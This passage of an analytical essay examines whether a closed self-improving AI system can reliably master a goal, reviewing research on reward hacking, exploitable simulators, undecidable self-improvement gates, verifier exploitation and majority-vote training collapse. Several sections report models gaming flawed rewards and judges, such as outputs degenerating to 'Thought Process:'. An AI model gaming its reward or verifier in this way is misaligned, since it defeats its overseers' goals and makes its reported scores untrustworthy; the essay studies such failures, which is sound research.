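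Some errors in the reward even help. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 89 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 10 per cent and the best one 1 per cent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The initial push towards the mediocre answer is almost five times as strong as the push towards the best one, because the mediocre answer is more common. A proxy that gives the mediocre answer no reward removes the push towards it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that mediocre answers can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time, and that underrating them can therefore speed up progress on the true reward. Partial credit, which helped Clay and colleagues' model with its competition problem, can hinder training when the starting model produces partly correct answers much more often than correct ones.

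Some reward errors are harmless, at least over a limited period of training, such as a wrong reward for an answer the model hardly ever gives. The proofs of this assume a simplified model, a single prompt and exact averages instead of samples. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward quality that allowed for these effects usually predicted the results of training better than a plain count of misranked answers, but their predictions were sometimes still poor. So although the relevant standard is whether feedback agrees with its purpose along the path training takes, designers have no reliable way to certify this in advance.

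Designers can check in advance whether a proxy correlates with the true goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose proxies because they correlate with the goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times, so speed looks like a sensible reward for a few self-driving cars that are supposed to ease congestion. But the cars could raise the average speed by blocking the slip roads and keeping other drivers off the motorway.

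A proxy reward can correlate almost perfectly with the true reward and still lead an agent to behave disastrously. Suppose the observer's true reward is equally often +1 and −1 in ordinary behaviour, and the proxy always matches it except for one trick, which ordinary behaviour includes once in a million steps. The trick earns +10 from the proxy and −10 from the observer. The correlation in ordinary behaviour is about 0.9998, but an agent that maximises the proxy will perform only the trick.

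Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the agent for moving away from the familiar behaviour, measured by the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. They prove that the proxy score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement. In their tests, which included traffic control, blood-sugar regulation and a language model, agents trained this way did better on the true reward. A closed system could use this method, since the designers can install the penalty and the familiar policy at the start. But the designers would need to know the strength of the correlation, because a weaker one calls for a larger penalty. The penalty also limits how far the agent can depart from what it was already doing, while Schaul's agent is supposed to go vastly beyond its starting point.

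### Errors in a simulated world

A correct reward is not enough if the agent trains in an inaccurate environment. For driving or robotics, a closed system needs a simulator, or world model, to predict what each action leads to. If the simulated brakes work too well, fast driving may score higher than careful driving in the simulator but lower on the road, even though the reward function is the same in both.

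*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with reward hacking. The reward now stays fixed while the rules for what happens next differ. Two such sets of rules, T and T′, are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The main result is the same as for rewards. On any set of policies with room for a small step in every direction, two sets of rules are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies again makes no difference.

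Simulators needed a new proof because the method of changing the true reward until two policies tie does not carry over to them, and neither does the guarantee for finite lists. There are two reasons for this. First, a policy's score changes in proportion to the rewards but not to the transition probabilities, since an error early in an episode alters everything that follows. Second, probabilities cannot be varied as freely as rewards, because they must lie between zero and one and add up to one.

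The paper's counterexample has two rooms with two buttons each. The agent starts in either room with equal probability and earns 1 for pressing left in the first room or right in the second. One policy always presses the rewarded button, a second always presses the other button, and a third always presses left. However the buttons move the agent between rooms, the first policy earns the most, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every possible simulator therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so none is imperfect in the relevant sense. This disproves the general guarantee, but it poses little danger because any simulator would work. Nobody has yet found conditions under which a finite list of policies always allows a safe simulator that ranks some of them differently from reality.

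More usefully, the paper works out how far ahead an agent can plan before serious reversals become possible. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for any situation and action, measured from 0 to 1. Let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the score, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Then the two worlds cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than

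B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

in both directions at once. The table gives B as a share of h, the highest possible score.

| Effective horizon | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 steps | 49.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

If designers will tolerate reversals up to some size ε, the agent is safe with any horizon shorter than √(ε/δ). Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate. This limit is a worst case, and most errors do less damage. But δ is the largest error anywhere, including in situations that no data covered. If the simulator gets even one transition completely wrong, δ equals 1 and the guarantee hardly extends beyond one step.

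Robotics researchers already shorten the horizon. *WoVR* (2026) found that errors accumulated over long imagined sequences until the simulator showed successes that would have been failures in reality. Starting the sequences close to the decisive moments, such as contact with an object, gave the errors less time to build up.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) shows how hard it can be to notice such failures from inside the simulator. Kieto trained an agent in a learned simulator of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, then tested it in the real game. Early agents won no real games. Longer practice episodes and a revised reward raised the win rate to a third, but with further training the agent repeatedly collapsed, from about 30 wins in 60 real games to eight or fewer within four to six updates. It was learning to avoid fights because the simulator overstated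 the benefit of gathering experience in safety. During one collapse, the reward inside the simulator correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and none of the other internal measures Kieto tried did much better, while the number of kills in real games correlated with wins at 0.84.

Removing the penalty for dying and making two other changes stopped the collapses. Kieto kept retraining the simulator on the agent's latest real games, and held the agent close to the version that had won most often in real games. The final agent won 421 of 600 new games, or 70.2 per cent, all from one side of the map. From the other side, neither it nor the opponent's program ever won. The agent learned only from simulated play, but the system was not closed, because Kieto used real games to correct the simulator and select the agents.

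On the usual test, which uses its original data, the simulator predicted the right number of destroyed towers, but on the final agent's games it predicted 1.79 times the real number. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, likewise observes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy leads to. A closed system cannot receive new recordings of those situations. Chess does not have this problem because its simulator is the game itself.

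### Why a closed system cannot repair its feedback

Outside a closed system, people usually find the flaws in a reward by watching how an agent trained on it behaves. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) turned this into a procedure in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train an agent on the flawed reward, show people examples of its behaviour next to those of a safe reference policy, and ask which they prefer. A program uses the answers to learn a correction, which mainly lowers the reward where it was too high. They then retrain the agent and repeat the process. A reward that produces very bad behaviour may need correcting for only a few transitions. On a set of standard tests, the method needed far fewer human judgements than learning a reward from scratch.

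The judgements are easy to make because they come after the agent has found the flaw. The designers of a closed system have to provide theirs beforehand. They can store a million comparisons, but only of behaviour that they or an earlier agent thought of. An agent that gets better at earning reward also gets better at finding behaviour that nobody compared. An agent that plays chess badly loses and can learn from the defeat, but when the reward is wrong, the agent's exploits earn high scores, which look like success from inside the system.

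*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes this erosion with a rough formula. Let ρ stand for how well the internal score agrees with the external one, and θ for the agent's parameters. The paper supposes that

dρ/dt ≈ −γ‖dθ/dt‖

where γ is a positive constant, so that agreement falls in proportion to the speed at which the agent changes. To keep improving, the system must from time to time get a better score, for example from new human data or a stronger teacher. On this formula, slower training would only delay the loss, because the total depends on how far the parameters travel. Kieto's results suggest that even the delay is not assured. A lower learning rate made each update about a third as large, yet the collapse took just as many updates.

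The formula is a heuristic and cannot hold for all feedback. The rules of chess stay aligned with the observer's standard however many games the agent plays, because they are the standard. Alignment declines only when the feedback is a proxy that differs from what the observer wants in situations the agent has not yet reached. Stored human preferences are proxies of this kind, as are learned judges, which also have other problems. Designers who cannot write down the observer's standard exactly must therefore anticipate the differences that a much more capable agent would find.

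### How much of the observer's standard fits in at the start

There is also a limit on how much about the observer's values the designers can convey. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity. People can form only a simplified judgement of what they want, and can express only part of that judgement. Suppose that the observer might have any one of M sets of values, all equally likely, and that feedback carries at most C bits about which it is. If acting on the wrong set always loses at least L, the average loss is at least

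L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

whenever this is positive. With 1,024 possible sets of values and four bits of feedback, the loss is at least half of L. With about a million possible sets, it is at least three quarters.

Cao concludes that more labels cannot lower this floor. This assumes that each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn target about which earlier feedback reveals nothing, an assumption that does not suit an observer with settled values. If the values stay the same, more labels can help a great deal, provided they reveal something new. For example, three answers of four bits each could together supply the ten bits needed to pick out one set of values from 1,024.

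For a closed system, C should therefore stand for everything the starting material reveals about the observer's values, including the text, the examples and the reward. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of training can add to it. If an observer has a hundred independent yes-or-no preferences and the starting material carries 60 bits about them, the chance that the agent gets all hundred right is at most 61 per cent, and it may be far lower. Whether this matters depends on whether the possible sets of values are clearly separated, as Cao assumes, so that the best action for one is distinctly bad for all the others. If they are not, an agent that is right about 99 preferences may satisfy the observer perfectly well. Cao says that the link between wrong values and actual losses has to be checked for each task.

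Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, examines how much two parties must communicate before they agree on what is valuable. Even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the number of messages his procedure needs for a single task grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million situations, and forty make about a trillion. More tasks and more parties add to the total, and Nayebi proves that no procedure can avoid this growth when the number of either is exponentially large. In a closed system, the whole exchange would have to happen before training began.

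These figures assume that the parties start with different expectations about the world. If they share the same expectations, the number of messages depends only on how close and how certain the agreement must be, according to an earlier result that Nayebi cites. Agreement to within 0.1 with 90 per cent certainty then takes on the order of a thousand messages, however many situations there are. A model trained on human writing shares many expectations with people, so it should need much less explanation than a party that doesn't share them. Nobody has measured how much less, and the overlap is likely to be smallest in situations that no person has written about, which a self-improving agent may be the first to reach.

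## Whether a system can judge its own improvement

Designers who cannot foresee every situation could let the system judge its own improvement. It would propose a change to its agent, test the result and keep the change if the test showed an improvement. Some automated research systems already work this way, using a test suite, a reward model or a second language model to decide what to keep. In a closed system, nobody can correct these judgments.

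In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic judge could always correctly decide if a change to an agent is an improvement. They treat agents as programs and call the judge a gate. A gate takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and accepts or rejects q after a finite time. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate is both sound and complete if q can be any program.

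### A program that is good only if rejected

Suppose that a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current agent p outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposed replacement q works as follows:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so accepting it is a mistake. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so rejecting it is a mistake. This argument requires q to pass its own code to the gate as input, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

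The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, such as an average reward or a success rate on a set of tasks, provided that some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack. Being better than p is such a property. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the gate, and they use the same construction against other kinds of judge.

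Moser and colleagues also show that no search procedure can find an improvement every time the list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This holds even though the search has to find only one improvement, not judge every candidate. Their list consists of one special program and endless copies of p. The special program runs the search, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if the search does not. The search therefore either picks a program that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

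Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. If a gate had at most a one-in-three chance of error on every candidate, an ordinary program could go through all the gate's possible coin tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever this was at least a half. That program would be a gate that never errs, which the first theorem rules out. Even if its code were kept secret, the gate would still misjudge some candidate, though that candidate would be harder to find.

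Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every change is sound. A more useful gate accepts a change only when given a proof that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites its own code, works this way. But any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. With the score above, a proof that q is better than p must show that p fails. A program can fail by running forever, and no proof system can prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does.

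These results concern the worst case. Every gate misjudges some candidate, but an ordinary training loop may never propose that candidate, so the theorems do not show that such loops fail. Schaul's claim requires only a judge that is right about the changes the system considers.

### What a time limit repairs

The impossibility disappears if the score has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite. The gate can then run every candidate for the permitted number of steps, T, and compare the results. The program that was good only if rejected now scores 0 because it runs out of time. It has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps because it tests candidates for up to T steps each. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the same obstacle in the same way. Schaul's finite-time scores also avoid it.

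However, the gate's decisions are now correct only for the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true score. In a version with ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
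|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

No program here runs the gate or refers to itself. The measured score is a flawed proxy, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that nearly all flawed proxies allow such reversals. Testing the agents again with a longer time limit would expose the loss. A closed system could do this on its own, because the longer test needs more computing time but no outside information. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

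### Learning from an imperfect verifier

Real judges make mistakes on ordinary material too. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when a model repeatedly generates data and trains on what remains after a verifier rejects some of it.

They analyse linear regression, where the task is to estimate the coefficients θ* in

y = xᵀθ* + noise

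The model makes its first estimate from a small set of real data and then generates its own. The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a data point if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r is its tolerance and σ_c an allowance for noise. The model never sees θ_c, only the verdicts.

Suppose there is one coefficient, whose true value is 10. The verifier's belief is 10.5, and the model's first estimate is 8. The model generates values around 8, and the verifier rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, so the average of the remaining values is closer to 10.5. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief, the estimates develop like this:

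| Round | Estimate | Distance from verifier's belief | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9.88 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 10.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The model improves quickly, comes close to the truth, and then moves past it towards the verifier's mistake. Yi and colleagues prove the general result that, after k rounds,

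E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + a noise term

where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise term tends to zero if the number of accepted data points per round grows without limit. A stricter verifier gets the model to θ_c sooner, but the destination is the same. In the long run, then, the method helps if the verifier's belief is closer to the truth than the model's first estimate was, and does harm if it is further away.

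Without a verifier, the model would only imitate itself, which cannot improve it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves for a related setting that such a model's error can at best stay close to its initial level, if the model generates enough data.

Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in real models as well. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and had a verifier select the most realistic tenth of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers that had seen fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with weak ones the generator levelled off early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, a small language model improved for several rounds and then stabilised, while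 a model without a verifier hardly changed.

These verifiers had information that the models lacked. The best image verifier was trained on 120 times as many real digits as the generator, and the summary verifier compared each summary with one written by a person. In a closed system, such a verifier would be part of the starting material, which limits how far the system can improve.

In the regression result, the verifier most readily accepts the data it would expect if its belief were true, so at worst the model adopts that belief. This is optimistic, because a learned judge may give its highest scores to outputs that nobody would defend. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a judge that tended to accept answers with a typical opening for reasoning. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

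A better judge can delay such exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using feedback from a verifier that checked its answers against a list of criteria. With a weak verifier, the model's performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a strong verifier, the model was still improving on that test when training ended.

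### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest way for a language model to judge itself is to answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards every attempt that gave that answer, so it needs no other judge or answer key.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested it on three sets of American competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first the model did at least as well as one trained with the correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings and also tried four rewards for confidence instead of agreement, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even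 with the most stable settings for the majority vote, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

The way the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a model's uncertainty about the next word is low when it repeats itself.

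More computation did not prevent collapse, which matters for Schaul's expectation that the problem of scale will resolve itself. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version. With 32 attempts per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight, it remained stable for a full pass through the data, even though a vote over more attempts should be more reliable.

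He et al. attribute the collapse to sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. In their analysis, a full update on one problem multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 40 per cent rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 per cent over four updates. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases.

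Sharpening does not explain two of their other results. One is that the method can make a model's single attempts more accurate than its majority vote was before training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a small set of competition problems without the answers. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts was right on 51 per cent of the problems. After training, single attempts were right 68 per cent of the time.

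The other concerns the number of problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and always collapsed with 512 or more. It improved on other problems even when the researchers chose 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Becoming surer of these mostly wrong answers should not, by itself, have made the model better at other problems.

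### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how wrong votes can still lead to progress. Each training step combines updates from many problems, all of which change the same parameters. At normal batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote on one problem therefore does little damage unless wrong votes on other problems push the parameters in the same direction.

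In a batch of B problems, updates that share a direction add up to a total that grows roughly in proportion to B, while errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only as √B. The table applies the researchers' formula to a batch in which a quarter of the votes are wrong, and gives the size of the resulting sideways error as a share of the correct total. It assumes that the correct updates are as closely aligned as in one of the researchers' measurements, and that each error is as large as a correct update.

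| Problems in the batch | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors as aligned as the correct updates |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 19% | 30% |
| 2,560 | 7% | 26% |
| 25,600 | 2% | 25% |

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within the margin of error. When they deliberately reversed 20 per cent of the correct verdicts at random, the direction did not change. When they instead reversed 20 per cent according to a rule based on response length, the cosine between the two directions fell from about 1 to 0.29. At 31 per cent, the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

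*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found the same for faulty verifiers. It held constant the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. The more problems shared that answer, the more the model exploited it. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. A single error rate, such as the average J in Rad and colleagues' analysis, therefore cannot predict how much harm a judge will do.

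However, good individual steps do not guarantee a good result. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy of its majority answer rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent when it was trained with majority votes, and to 84.5 per cent when it was trained with correct answers. Over the nine steps they examined for accumulated error, errors from different steps added up slightly faster than they would have if their directions had been unrelated.

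Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how a small shared error might grow into a collapse, and why this would depend on the number of problems. In Ding's model there are N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. Training changes some parameters that affect only one problem and one that affects all of them, such as a general bias towards answer A. If zᵢ measures how strongly the agent prefers A on problem i, then on average

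dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩

Here η is the learning rate, F(zᵢ) is the push from the majority vote on problem i, ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. The first term makes the agent more confident in its answer to each problem, and the second moves all the answers in the same direction.

If A is the more likely answer on half the problems and B on the other half, their updates to the shared parameter cancel. Suppose chance then makes A slightly more likely on every problem. Updates from the problems that favour A get stronger as their answers become more certain, while updates from the rest get weaker, so the shift towards A grows. With three votes per problem, this continues as long as the probability of A is between about 21 and 79 per cent on each problem. Outside that range, the votes are so nearly unanimous that more certainty weakens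 the updates, and the shift shrinks.

The agent collapses if the tilt grows large enough to reverse some of its answers before it has settled on an answer to each problem. Because of the 1/N in the first term, settling takes longer when there are more problems, while the tilt grows at the same rate. In one set of simulations, the threshold for collapse was about 536 problems. Well above it, the agent ended up giving every problem the same answer, and the reward rose to 99.9 per cent while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60.

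Ding's explanation fits a detail of the experiments by He and colleagues that would otherwise be surprising. They used 32 problems at each step, so in 600 steps the model trained on each problem 600 times when the training set had 32 problems, but only about once when it had 16,384. Yet the larger set led to collapse. Repetition therefore cannot have been the main cause here, although Wilson and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems.

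The explanation still needs to be tested on a pretrained language model. Ding tested it on a small network that compared two sums of three digits. A version designed to have no shared bias never collapsed, and adding a strong shared bias made almost every run collapse. But measurements taken before training predicted the outcome no better than guessing that every run would collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

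Rising agreement is not evidence of improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* describes a system that trained on evidence it had generated. The system remained perfectly consistent with that evidence, but its accuracy by an outside standard hardly changed. Another system, which searched for explanations and had an independent verifier test them, reached 100% accuracy, more than 45 percentage points higher.

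### When checking is easier than producing

He and colleagues had more success with a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. For example, 3, 7, 8 and 25 can make 14 as (25 − 7)/3 + 8. Four different numbers allow 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, but checking an answer takes one short calculation. The researchers had the model judge its own expressions and used its judgements as the reward. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. The score of Qwen3-1.7B, in a version trained to follow instructions, rose from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent.

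In this experiment, as with majority voting, the model judged its own answers. But the numbers in the puzzle determine whether an expression is right, and the model could check this by calculating. A majority vote depends only on the model's answers, so the model can always earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

Checking work also seems easier than producing it in advanced mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to very hard problems. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would match the share written correctly. Still, a model that exceeds it has some ability to recognise its own mistakes.

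The advantage is less dependable for facts. A person who does not know when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date by thinking about it. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were reliably better at verifying than at recalling only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. An earlier study that it cites found no advantage on a standard set of factual questions. Self-checking is therefore weakest on contingent information that a closed system's starting material covers poorly, which is where the system most needs help.

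In open-ended reasoning, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models had trouble telling plausible but flawed arguments from sound ones. Training on their own verdicts mostly made the models more confident in the methods they already used. The largest gains came from a final round of training with correct verdicts.

An easy check is of little use if the producer can learn to cause the checker's errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model tries it and the judge rewards it. In its experiments, only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses fitted any of 14 known patterns of cheating. But a rare exploit can have a large effect on hard problems, because it may be the only attempt that earns a reward. The usual training method compares each attempt with the others on the same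 problem, so if only one of 16 attempts earns a reward, it gets almost four times the weight it would get if half of them did. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on problems just beyond the model's abilities, which are the ones it would have to solve to improve.

A system's ability to check solutions must also keep pace with its ability to produce them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at verifying its own solutions, but training it to verify made it better at solving. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) used this connection after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Further training with feedback from a trained verifier raised performance by another 30 per cent.

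A closed system could alternate between training its producer and its checker, but it would need a way to tell whether the checker had improved. If it used another judge for this, it would need a way to evaluate that judge too. The series has to end in a check that works equally well however capable the producer becomes, such as evaluating an arithmetic expression. Chen and colleagues accordingly rank the available signals by how far they allow a training loop to go. Running code and checking formal proofs rank highest, followed by learned judges, and then a model's own confidence or agreement.

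## Whether the three conditions are jointly sufficient

Schaul's paper gives two answers to whether an agent with reliable feedback, broad experience and powerful computers must master what the observer wants. In the abstract, Schaul claims mastery "as long as" the three conditions hold, which makes them sufficient. The section that introduces the conditions calls them necessary, a much weaker claim, because an agent could then meet all three and still fail. Later Schaul returns to the stronger claim, writing that, given broad data and a robust, aligned critic, only the amount of resources limits how far the agent can improve.

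The argument for sufficiency can be set out as follows.

1. The agent's feedback is informative about the desired capability, and it agrees with the observer's standard for as long as the system runs.
2. The agent's experience keeps covering everything the observer cares about.
3. The agent has enough memory and computing power.
4. Whenever 1 to 3 hold for some capability, the agent goes on improving until it has mastered it.
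5. Therefore an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability for which 1 to 3 hold.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Schaul supports it with past results from large-scale reinforcement learning. He grants that the details of a problem affect how efficiently an agent learns, but writes that "the asymptotic outcome seems a foregone conclusion". He also cites the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, who argued that relying on more computation has worked better than building in human knowledge.

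This record is weak evidence for a claim about every capability. Schaul's examples are successes, mostly in games with a definite winner, and researchers had chosen and adjusted the learning methods until they worked. In a footnote, Schaul also requires learning to be efficient enough to keep benefiting from scale, which is a condition on the learning method that the three conditions leave out.

A fair test of premise 4 needs cases in which all three conditions seem to hold. That rules out unmeasured facts about the world and hopeless games, where the agent gets no informative feedback, and the thirty-button lock, where it lacks coverage.

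### Going round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, the rules settle who has won, the agent can try every move as often as it likes, and it needs to store only three probabilities. Suppose the observer wants a player that no opponent can beat in the long run, which means playing each move a third of the time. One obvious method is to train each new version to beat the latest one. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again, and more computing power only makes this cycle run faster. Progress looks perfect from inside the system because every version beats its predecessor, but every version from the third onwards loses to the one two places before it.

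Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when this method can be trusted. Let φ(v, w) measure how well player v does against player w. A game is transitive if each player has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, a version of the agent that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, each player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play against the latest version works when the game is close to transitive, as chess and Go seem to be.

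Their remedy is to keep the earlier versions. The system works out the best mixture of the versions it has, trains a new one to beat that mixture, and adds it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, a system that starts with rock adds paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is paper alone, so it adds scissors. The best mixture of all three is a third of each, which nothing can beat, so the search ends. This method greatly outperformed ordinary self-play in experiments on games in which players divide limited resources among several contests. A variant that encourages agents to build on their strengths did even better.

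Both methods use the same rules and the same results of play, but only one reaches the goal. So Premise 4 can be true only if it means that some learning algorithm succeeds, not that every one does. But this version is too easy to satisfy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that ignores its feedback and plays each move with probability one third succeeds immediately without learning anything. For the premise to be about learning, it must specify a class of problems and require a single algorithm to succeed on all of them without being given in advance which one it faces.

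### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The reward, which depended on the distance the ant covered and the effort it used, was also the researchers' measure of performance. In one experiment the floor's friction stayed the same for 50 million steps, and every episode began from a standard position. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

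Most units in the network had become dormant, hardly responding to any input. Researchers call the result loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it means that the network loses the ability to learn, not just what it has learned. The environment never changed, but the ant's behaviour did, which changed the data the network received.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the collapse by resetting a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step and slightly penalizing large weights. This case also shows that the choice of algorithm matters, and it raises the question of whether a larger network alone would have been enough.

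Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of text per turn. At the end of each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. Practice in other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after about

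T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

turns. For a billion parameters, the fitted formula predicts about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. It also implies that a model needs about sixteen times as many parameters to put off the decline for ten times as long.

These predictions go well beyond the models tested, and the measured losses were small in the larger ones. But the three smallest models also declined when they trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. If the formula holds, enough capacity can protect a training run of any given length, but no fixed capacity can protect a process meant to improve without limit. It would need a network that keeps growing or a learning method that keeps the network adaptable.

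### Tasks that no program can perform

Some well-defined capabilities are impossible for any algorithm. An observer might want an agent that can tell whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this.

*Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey of such results, also describes a game with only three moves, which Michael Rabin devised in 1957. Player A names a number x₁, player B replies with x₂, and A names x₃. A wins if

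x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃)

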